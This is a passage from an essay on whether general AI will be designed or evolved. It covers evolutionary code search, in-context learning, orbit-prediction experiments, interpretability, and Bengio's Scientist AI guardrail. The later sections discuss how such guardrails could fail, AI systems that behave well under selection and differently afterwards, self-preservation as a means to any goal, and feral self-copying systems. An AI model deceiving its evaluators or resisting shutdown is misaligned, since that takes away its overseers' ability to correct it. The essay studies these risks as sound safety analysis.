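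In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most and improved on it for several. They describe the process as a loop that mimics natural selection, except that the mutations are informed changes to the code rather than random ones. AlphaEvolve therefore needs only thousands of suggestions from its language model, while its predecessor needed millions.

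Some blind variety still seems to help. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many suggestions as an expensive one, but each cost so much less that the total was lower. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

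Reports differ on how much work people contribute. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the score so that it led to valid solutions. Both can be true, because finding out what is wrong with a score may take much longer than writing it. AlphaEvolve also struggles when small improvements don't show up in the score, and it can't be used where each test needs a person to run an experiment. Nobody has a suitable score for general intelligence, which was already the difficulty with Hillis's plan.

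People do have ways to score learning algorithms in narrower settings. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find new learning methods for games in which players can't see everything, as in poker. The new methods beat the best existing ones using techniques that were not obvious.

### An agent that edits itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs can almost never be found for useful programs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, including Clune, replaced the proof with a test.

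The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The agent reads records of its own failures and edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on real software problems. Agents that still work go into the archive even if their scores are mediocre, because their descendants may do better.

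The agents' success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on a set of real bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second set of programming problems in several languages. Versions of the system that couldn't change how they edited themselves did worse, as did versions that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive. The useful inventions included replacing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and producing several solutions before picking one. A competent engineer can understand these inventions and might have thought of them.

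The search improved the tools and procedures the language model used but never changed its weights, which gradient descent had already trained. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether a search could produce the model itself. It does blur Byrnes's distinction between outer and inner algorithms, because the agent produced in one round does the editing in the next.

### Learning inside the context window

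The strongest counterexample was probably already available to Byrnes in 2021. Language models can learn from the text in their context window, which is the text they can take into account at once, without changing their weights. They do this with an algorithm that gradient descent, not a person, found while training them to predict text.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on made-up problems. Each problem listed some inputs and outputs of a different hidden function, and the transformer had to predict the output for one more input. For example, if the function adds fixed multiples of two numbers, and (1, 0) gives 2 while (0, 1) gives 3, then (2, 1) must give 7. On new functions of this kind, with twenty numbers instead of two, the transformer was about as accurate as least squares, the standard statistical method. It had learned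 a general procedure for fitting such functions.

It is harder to tell whether examples teach a large model something new or remind it of what it learned in training. Brown and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-3 got 34 per cent of three-digit additions right without examples and 80 per cent when the prompt included some solved ones. But GPT-3's training data already contained many addition problems, and the examples may mostly have shown it what kind of answer to give.

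Byrnes had said that an AGI should be able to read a book and then understand the subject better. A commenter asked why GPT-3, which could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, didn't count as a learning algorithm that a search had discovered. Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 learned in a sense, but thought it was the wrong sort of learning for AGI. People who see a banana hat for the first time understand it immediately by combining what they know about bananas and hats. They can't learn linear algebra that way, because each idea builds on others that are also new, and he thinks this requires lasting changes to the connections in the brain. Another commenter suggested that an AI could store the new ideas in an external memory. Byrnes doubted that this would be enough, because someone who has repaired bicycles for years has thousands of small pieces of knowledge that come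 to mind when they are relevant, whereas notes have to be looked up.

He has kept to this view. In 2025 he wrote that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that someone will eventually discover, and that superintelligence will then take surprisingly little computation. He uses "AGI" to mean the ability to figure out things one doesn't know, and he thinks exams mostly test existing knowledge. His usual example of what language models can't do is found a company and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People went to the moon without any outside intelligence assigning the tasks and keeping the project on course, and he thinks language models still need people to do this for them.

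AI systems' results in mathematics in 2026 count against the stronger form of this argument. Claude's August result on the Riemann hypothesis came after 650 failed ideas, and to solve open problems that year, AI systems had to figure out things nobody knew. Their weights stayed fixed while they worked. This shows that a system can keep building on its own new ideas for the length of a research project by writing them down. It doesn't show that notes can replace years of practice in a job, which is the main subject of Byrnes's company example.

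### AI systems as AI researchers

If language models can figure things out, they might invent the learning algorithm that Byrnes thinks they lack. *The Station* (2025) describes a simulated research community in which AI agents choose what to study and build on one another's work. The agents set records on several benchmarks, and their tasks included designing network architectures and optimization algorithms.

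The companies that build the models now use them in this way every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks its agents received that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent without help in October, compared with 23 per cent in March. The agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on a training run, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

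A success rate of 46 per cent is less limiting if someone can recognise the failures and let the agent try again. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and the attempts are independent, an agent with one attempt at each task has a 0.46¹⁰ chance of finishing, or about 1 in 2,400. If a reliable test detects each failure and the agent may try each task up to three times, its chance of success rises to 84 per cent on each task and 18 per cent on the whole project. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it again, and many research tasks have no reliable test.

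People still make most of the larger decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, and that a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This fits Byrnes's picture of angels, although the success rate on shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

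Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She bases this on an investigation by colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and adds that extrapolating a compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. It is far from certain that the acceleration will compound, because AI can speed up coding a great deal while experiments still have to wait for computers.

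An AI system that designs AI by hypothesis and test could belong to either the design route or the evolutionary one, depending on what it does with its reasons. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a language model proposes enlarging an image classifier so that it can learn more complex features, and changing its optimizer to stop it from memorising its training examples. AlphaEvolve scores the two changes together. Selection depends only on the score, so if the enlargement helps a lot and the new optimizer does slight harm, the combination still survives, along with the mistaken reason for changing the optimizer.

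An engineer would test the changes separately, find that the optimizer was a mistake, and ask why. An AI agent can do the same. It is then designing, because it traces the cause of a weakness and thinks of a change to fix it, as Turing hoped his experimenter would. But on the design route people understand what the parts do, and an agent can understand this without their understanding it. If researchers read its hypotheses and check its experiments, they have designed the new system with the agent's help. If they look only at the final score, they understand the system no better than if it had evolved, however good the agent's reasons were.

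## Does the separation arise without being designed?

If a search or ordinary training separated explanatory from intuitive knowledge without being designed to, engineers wouldn't need to build the separation in. Researchers have found unplanned order inside brains and networks, but "order" can mean distinct parts, correct causal content, or knowledge that the system can state and criticise.

A useful store of theories would need separable parts, correct causal content, and contents that can be stated. Finding one of these properties in a machine is poor evidence for the other two. A clockwork model of the solar system has separable parts. Each planet has its own gears, so a repairer can adjust Mars without disturbing Venus. But its causal content is wrong, because nothing in it corresponds to gravity, and the model Earth would keep circling if someone removed the model Sun. A child who catches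 balls has some correct causal content, since she runs further back for a harder throw, but she can't state it. An astrologer can state a theory and defend it at length, although it is false.

### Modules that nobody planned

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and had to output 1 when X differed from Y and Z also differed from W. With this goal fixed, evolution produced working circuits with no clear division into parts. The researchers then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and a version that replaced "and" with "or". This time the circuits evolved one module that compared X with Y, another that compared Z with W, and a few gates that combined the results.

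The gate counts help to explain this. Comparing two inputs takes four NAND gates, and combining two comparisons takes two more gates for "and" or three for "or". In a modular circuit, the eight gates that make the two comparisons can stay the same when the goal changes, and a few mutations to the other gates are enough. A non-modular circuit may need rewiring throughout. Modules did not evolve when the changing goals shared no sub-problems, and evolved modules faded once the goal stopped changing.

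In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved modular networks even though the goal stayed fixed. The networks received eight pixels and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. When networks were selected only for accuracy, no run produced one that split into a left half and a right half. When selection also favoured fewer connections, more than half of the runs did. Brains are under similar pressure, because nerve fibres take up space and use energy.

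Ordinary training provides these pressures only weakly. Text contains many tasks that share sub-problems, but developers usually mix the tasks together instead of alternating them, and a language model faces almost no penalty for an extra connection. The evolved modules also divided the work by sub-problem. The left and right halves of Clune's networks held the same kind of knowledge, and neither contained a theory. A module of theories would evolve this way only if the tasks kept changing while the same theories still applied, as when a physicist applies one law of gravity to falling balls, then tides, then moons.

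### How the brain divides the work

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews the evidence on how language relates to thought. In brain scans, the areas that process language respond strongly when people listen or read, but hardly at all when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some people whose strokes destroyed most of these areas can barely understand a sentence, yet they can still add, play chess and work out what caused what.

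The brain areas involved in physical intuition are less sharply defined. Jason Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, showed people unstable towers of blocks and asked either which way a tower would fall or whether it contained more blue or yellow blocks. The question about falling produced more activity in particular areas towards the front and top of the brain. These overlap with areas that people use for planning actions and for difficult tasks in general.

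So brains do divide their knowledge, but the division doesn't match the one between explanatory and intuitive knowledge. Patients who have lost their language areas can still reason about causes, which suggests that stating a theory and using it are partly separate abilities. Lynch's suggestion of a symbolic network and an intuitive network fits badly with this evidence, because grammar and logic are both symbolic but depend on different brain areas.

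Some of the division comes from learning. People who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex that responds to written words, in roughly the same place in every reader. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so natural selection can't have produced an area for it. Learning can evidently specialize part of a network for a new task, at least when the network starts with a brain's inherited wiring.

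### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Later that century, Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

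They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by examining how it generalised from a small amount of new data. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its sun. If the network works from states, it should give similar answers for two planets in nearly the same state, even in different systems, whatever new quantity it learns to calculate from those states. The researchers retrained copies of the network on 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples of a different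 quantity. The copies often gave different answers for planets in similar states, and similar answers for planets in very different ones.

They also retrained the network to predict the force itself and had a program search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
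|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. They imply that the force on a planet would be the same at twice the distance, when it would actually be a quarter as strong. A simple method that was given the true states and put through the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

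The program always returns some formula, even for predictions that are mostly error, so the table doesn't show that the network stores five laws. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the simple method received the planets' masses, which positions alone don't reveal. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where each visibly moves the other. The formula was then m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance, but much too fast, since going from 10 units to 20 reduces it by a factor of about 22,000 instead of four.

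Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones. But when Vafa and colleagues retrained one of them to reproduce the board, its boards were often wrong yet allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. It had learned as much about the board as its task required. This knowledge still helped with a different task. After retraining to identify which colour had more discs, a transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for one that started from random weights.

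The orbit network was small. It was trained only to predict positions, on data that included no text, and it couldn't run a program. The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee correct causal content, but it is weak evidence about larger networks that learn from varied material.

### What it took to get Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The network therefore started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never learned how the bins were arranged well enough to work out distances accurately. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. Their network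 predicted well but still resembled Kepler more than Newton, because its internal activity encoded the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly and the forces only roughly.

The network came to represent forces when it could see only the last two positions, which are all that Newton's laws need to predict the next one. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1 around the sun, in units where its acceleration and speed are also 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without a force, it would continue in a straight line and be at (1.020, 0.199) 0.2 units later. It actually goes to (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.040 towards the sun is the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step, 1 × 0.2². When the network saw only two positions, a linear formula applied to its activity accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the forces. With a hundred positions,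 the figure was about 90 per cent.

This result suggests that a network can hold explanatory content without a separate store, but Liu and colleagues chose to give the Newtonian network two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. The network that received a hundred positions made better long-range predictions, since noise affects a whole ellipse less than it affects a force calculated from two points. A developer who kept whichever network predicted best would therefore have discarded the Newtonian one.

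Some observations can't identify the law that produced them. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an object circling at radius 1 under either Newton's law or a spring-like law in which the pull grows with distance. If the two pulls are equal at radius 1, the motion is the same forever. As with the two lamps, someone has to intervene to tell the laws apart. If they release the object from rest at radius 2, it will accelerate inwards at 1/4 under Newton's law and at 2 under the spring-like law. This ambiguity doesn't explain the failure of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained, because its data included ellipses of many sizes. The distance changes along an ellipse, so the two laws predict different motions.

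Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, supplied more of the physics themselves. They trained a network that forecasts orbits to also output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts improved, even though it didn't use the angular momentum output to make them. For images of a swinging pendulum, they gave a model a component that learns how energy depends on position and then uses the equations of mechanics to compute the pendulum's motion. Over 20 seconds, the typical error in the angle was 13 degrees, compared with 50 for a model without the component.

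Some of the improvement may have come from data on accelerations, which only the model with the component received. Even so, a system designed to use a network to interpret images and an equation to predict motion did much better than a network alone. Christou and colleagues also found that a model that gets better at reporting a physical quantity doesn't necessarily get better at long forecasts, because a network can contain the right information and make little use of it.

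### Two ways to draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give nearly identical results but are very different inside. Kumar and colleagues took a few pictures, including one of a skull, from the website where Stanley had bred a car from an alien's face. Each picture on the site comes from a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. The team then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layout to draw the same pictures.

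In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the skull and spoil its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits what should be one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

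For example, a program could draw two eyes by ignoring whether a point is on the left or the right and colouring it black if (|x| − 0.3)² + y² < 0.01. Another program could draw the same face with a separate rule for each eye. Changing 0.01 to 0.02 in the first program enlarges both eyes. The second program is fractured, because someone has to find and change both rules to get the same result. If the number that sets the size of the left eye also moved the mouth, the second program would be entangled too.

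Visitors to the website had no fixed target, so a network whose mutations produced sensible new pictures was more likely to have descendants. This resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. Gradient descent had to match one fixed picture, and nothing in that task favoured a mouth that opens. Gradient descent might produce tidier networks if it had to draw millions of different faces. The comparison is based on a handful of pictures. The bred networks had also grown gradually from simpler ones, which may matter as much as the absence of a target.

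The bred skull's network has neatly separated parts but almost no causal content. One weight moves the mouth, but nothing in the network represents a joint or a muscle. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), the sequel to Thomas's paper, links the two problems through the earlier paper's point about interventions, which explains why ordinary tests can miss the difference. But separating a network's parts wouldn't correct its causal content, just as giving each planet its own gears doesn't add gravity to a clockwork model of the solar system.

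### Does each neuron have one job?

Researchers have long suspected that large networks are entangled because they have to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose two neurons have to record which of three concepts is present. They could use the pairs of values (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which, drawn as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. Later parts of the network can distinguish the concepts by combining both values, but the first neuron responds to all three. This arrangement is called superposition, and it would make single neurons almost useless as a guide to what a network contains.

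In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job when positive and negative outputs were counted separately, and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures came from neurons that had branched out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warned that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researcher includes.

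Other groups have reached similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as the artificial features researchers usually extract. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

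Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

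These results are stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture. A thousand neurons could each have one clear function and still split a single concept among them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact.

The number of neurons is a problem too. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost as good. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The connections can also mislead someone reading the weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*,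 explain that two components can have a strong connection even if they are never active together on real text, so a reader would infer a relationship that the model never uses.

Some researchers do not share Cammarata's optimism. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. Both sides could be right, since a reader can know what most words in a book mean and still follow hardly any of its argument.

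Even if researchers knew what every neuron does, they wouldn't have found theories in the network. They can test the claim that a neuron responds to do-it-yourself, but the neuron's activity isn't a claim about the world. Nothing in these findings suggests that training sets aside part of the network for statements that observations could refute.

### Stating a law and using it

Unlike the orbit network, language models can write down Newton's law. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested three of them (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five solar systems. For each system, they gave the models 450 planetary positions and the true force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. They mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. A physicist might have tried multiplying each number by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, noticed that the result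 was always about the same, and used it to calculate the missing numbers. Most of the models' answers were poor.

The test was tiny, newer models have since overtaken the ones it used, and a model that can run programs would have had a much easier time. But any of the three models could have stated the law and explained how astronomers found its limits. They could state and criticise this knowledge, but they mostly failed to use it where it applied. Liu and colleagues' network, by contrast, represented the forces in its activity but couldn't state a law, and the researchers found the forces only because they knew what to look for.

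Written reasoning is the closest that training has come to producing the separation. When a model works through a problem in text, its statements are outside its weights, and it can reread and correct them. Developers encouraged this by training models to reason at length, without building a store for theories. But models may not keep reasoning in writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Training that rewards only the answer does little to preserve the written steps once a model can reach the answer without them, much as Kashtan and Alon's modules faded once the goal stopped changing.

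## Which route gives people more control over the result?

If a model stops writing out its reasons, people can no longer check them before they act on its answer. A separate store of theories would restore that check. A doctor who found the statement "this drug is safe for people with kidney disease" in a medical AI's store could compare it with trial results and correct it. If the same claim were encoded in a network's weights instead, the doctor might learn of it only when a patient fell ill.

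The simplest safety argument for the design route is that people can read what the system knows, but this argument gets weaker as the store of knowledge grows. Reading Cyc's 30 million assertions at ten seconds each, for 2,000 hours a year, would take one person about 42 years. Nobody would have to read everything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that Scientist AI should summarise its reasons, and that a person or another AI could ask it to justify any step, as scientists do when they review one another's work. But reviewers find errors only in the steps they think to question. Reading statements one at a time can also miss problems that arise from combining them, such as the interaction between two software versions that made a telephone network fail.

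### Can a machine predict without wanting anything?

Bengio and colleagues argue that a machine trained only to predict need not have goals. They blame current training methods for goals that nobody chose. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which can favour flattery over truth.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a Predictor that would learn from a fixed set of records. Its training error would measure only how far its probabilities were from the ones the records support, and developers couldn't choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used the answers. For example, if a forecast that a candidate will win persuades people to vote for her, then rewarding a predictor for being right on election day also rewards it for swinging the election. Training only on past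 records avoids rewarding that influence. The paper also suggests asking the Predictor what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist, so that the forecast can't affect the outcome.

Software called a guardrail would check each answer before anyone saw it. It would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability p of some harm that people have specified, measured as the rise in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing an answer would raise the probability from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

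The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would defeat it. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce one. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

They sort untrained Predictors into groups with similar error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical replies to each. If 1 per cent of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

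Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes in a real network often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly treated one kind of flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one error, and such Predictors might be closer to one in a hundred. C is just as uncertain, and if it could be as large as 1/R, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous Predictors. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate R or C. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among many with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

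The argument also depends on several conditions that they state openly:

- Training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.
- Nobody has slanted the starting probabilities or the data to bring about a particular outcome.
- The Predictor interprets statements about harm much as people do.
- A perfectly honest Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail.

Even the last condition could fail, because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, every answer would pass the guardrail, but together they could raise the probability of disaster from one in a million to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues also leave out honest mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, and interactions between several Predictors. They admit that a network might have beliefs it can't express as statements, which would undo some of the benefit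 of requiring explanations.

They also don't want to start from an existing language model, so a developer who followed their design would give up the most capable starting point available.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A few lines of code would be enough to build a program that uses the Predictor to pursue a goal. The program could list a thousand possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each was to double a company's profits, and carry out the most promising one. The Predictor itself would still have no goal, but the program as a whole would pursue profit, and it would commit fraud if the Predictor rated fraud most likely to work.

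Bengio and colleagues accept that people will build such systems. They want any pursuit of goals to happen in explicit code that people can inspect, with the guardrail checking each action, but they leave the safety of these agents to later work. Explicit code gives people some control because somebody wrote the goal and can change it, whereas nobody knows where to look for a goal that a network picked up in training. But the person who writes the goal may choose a bad one, and anyone who can run the Predictor can also remove the guardrail.

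Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that people will settle for a machine without goals. He argues that even a robot waiter would need to set its own sub-goals, revise its plans and keep learning, and that these abilities would also let it deceive and disobey. Continued learning could undo any good behaviour it had when it left the factory. He thinks people can expect, at most, behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time, as with decent people and well-trained animals.

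However, Minai defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf, so the conflict with human control comes partly from his definition. A Predictor that could do the thinking in every scientific job wouldn't count as generally intelligent under that definition, but a hospital or a government might still want one.

### What evolution selected for and what people want

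The usual worry about the evolutionary route is that developers might select a machine for good behaviour and get one that pursues a different goal. The worry is based on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet people use contraception, and few men compete to donate sperm. Suppose a delivery robot always trains in streets where the charging point is beside the customer's door. It might learn to head for the charger instead of the door, and nobody would notice the difference until the two were in separate places.

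Some people add that the gap between evolution's criterion and what humans want became obvious only after human abilities increased sharply. They expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Quintin Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation. In most animals, nearly everything learned is lost at death, and the species keeps only a slight change in its genes. Once people could teach their children, some of the learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes.

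AI developers put most of their computation into training itself, rather than training a learner for billions of steps, deleting it, and then making one small change to its design. They therefore have no comparable store of discarded learning for a later system to use. Pope also denies that modern people are an example of a trained system changing its aims in new surroundings, because each generation learned its wants afresh in the world it was born into. People living in cities with contraceptives did not first form their wants on the savannah and then move.

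This is a good reason not to predict the speed of AI progress from human prehistory, but it is less reassuring about what aims AI systems will have. Pope agrees that AI systems doing AI research could cause a different kind of sudden jump, but expects the methods that keep models well behaved to keep working, because they have mostly kept working through the improvements people have made. People chose those improvements and could test them one at a time, whereas changes made by an AI system might be harder to follow.

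*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a genome can't practically specify an abstract goal such as having as many descendants as possible. Developers don't have to work through a genome, so evolution's failure to instil that goal is weak evidence that they will fail. The post accepts only that a process selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. A commenter points out that this worry doesn't depend on evolution, because a low training error doesn't reveal how a network achieves it. The network that predicted orbits without Newton's law is an example, although it involved knowledge instead of goals.

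Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two sides. In 2021 he argued that people will invent the learning algorithm themselves. In a 2025 thought experiment, he replaced evolution with a designer who gives early humans a learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as hunger and curiosity, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. She returns to find ice cream, birth control and video games. The drives she gave them still work, but people have used their learning to change the world those drives were meant for.

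Byrnes thinks today's language models can't yet do this to any great extent, because they don't permanently build on what they work out. Their good behaviour is therefore little evidence of how machines that do build on their ideas will behave. He takes seriously the optimists' reply that knowing what people want is often easier than bringing it about, since someone can oppose plagues without knowing how to make one. He also takes seriously their reply that developers can supervise their machines, which the absent designer didn't do. But he doubts people could keep judging the work of a machine whose ideas had moved far beyond theirs.

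The designer in his story understood the learning algorithm completely but still couldn't foresee what her creatures would want. Understanding how a machine learns therefore gives people much less control than understanding what it has learned. A machine with a readable store would give people more control only if the store contained the machine's aims, or if people could work them out from its contents.

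### Breeding dogs and releasing wolves

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that market competition will make AI systems selfish. There are many systems, some do better than others, and new ones inherit features from the successful ones. These are the usual conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that protect themselves and grab resources.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders wanted obedient animals, and a dog that bit people would often leave no puppies, so selection made many breeds less selfish. The important difference is who controls reproduction, and at present developers decide which AI systems to copy, change and release. If systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time, they would be like domestic animals gone feral, and Boudry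 and Friederich agree that selection could then make them dangerous. An AI that deliberately redesigned itself would be a different case, because its own plans would guide the changes.

Domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders can also get surprises when they don't understand what they are changing, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has nonetheless made flying safer, partly because an airline can lose its customers after a disaster. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are hard to understand. Buyers may also never notice that an AI system has misled them, whereas they would notice a plane crash.

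Breeding gives people control over traits they can see, but an AI system that understood the test could behave well during selection and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its motives only if it were already selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to a theory about natural selection, but they deliberately set aside another possible source of selfish behaviour. A machine can't finish its task if it is switched off, so protecting itself would help with almost any goal, including one its designers specified.

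### Translating a network into code

If training produces capable machines whose workings nobody understands, people could afterwards translate what the machines have learned into a form they can read. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building general intelligences that provably meet human-specified requirements, and call this the only path that guarantees control. They hope AI will make the work easier as it gets better at proving theorems and finding out how networks compute.

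Tegmark was also on the team that built one of the first fully automatic translators, described in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The team trained small networks that read a list one item at a time and pass a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For each task, their program found the simplest network that made no mistakes, tidied up its weights, and looked for a pattern in the hidden states.

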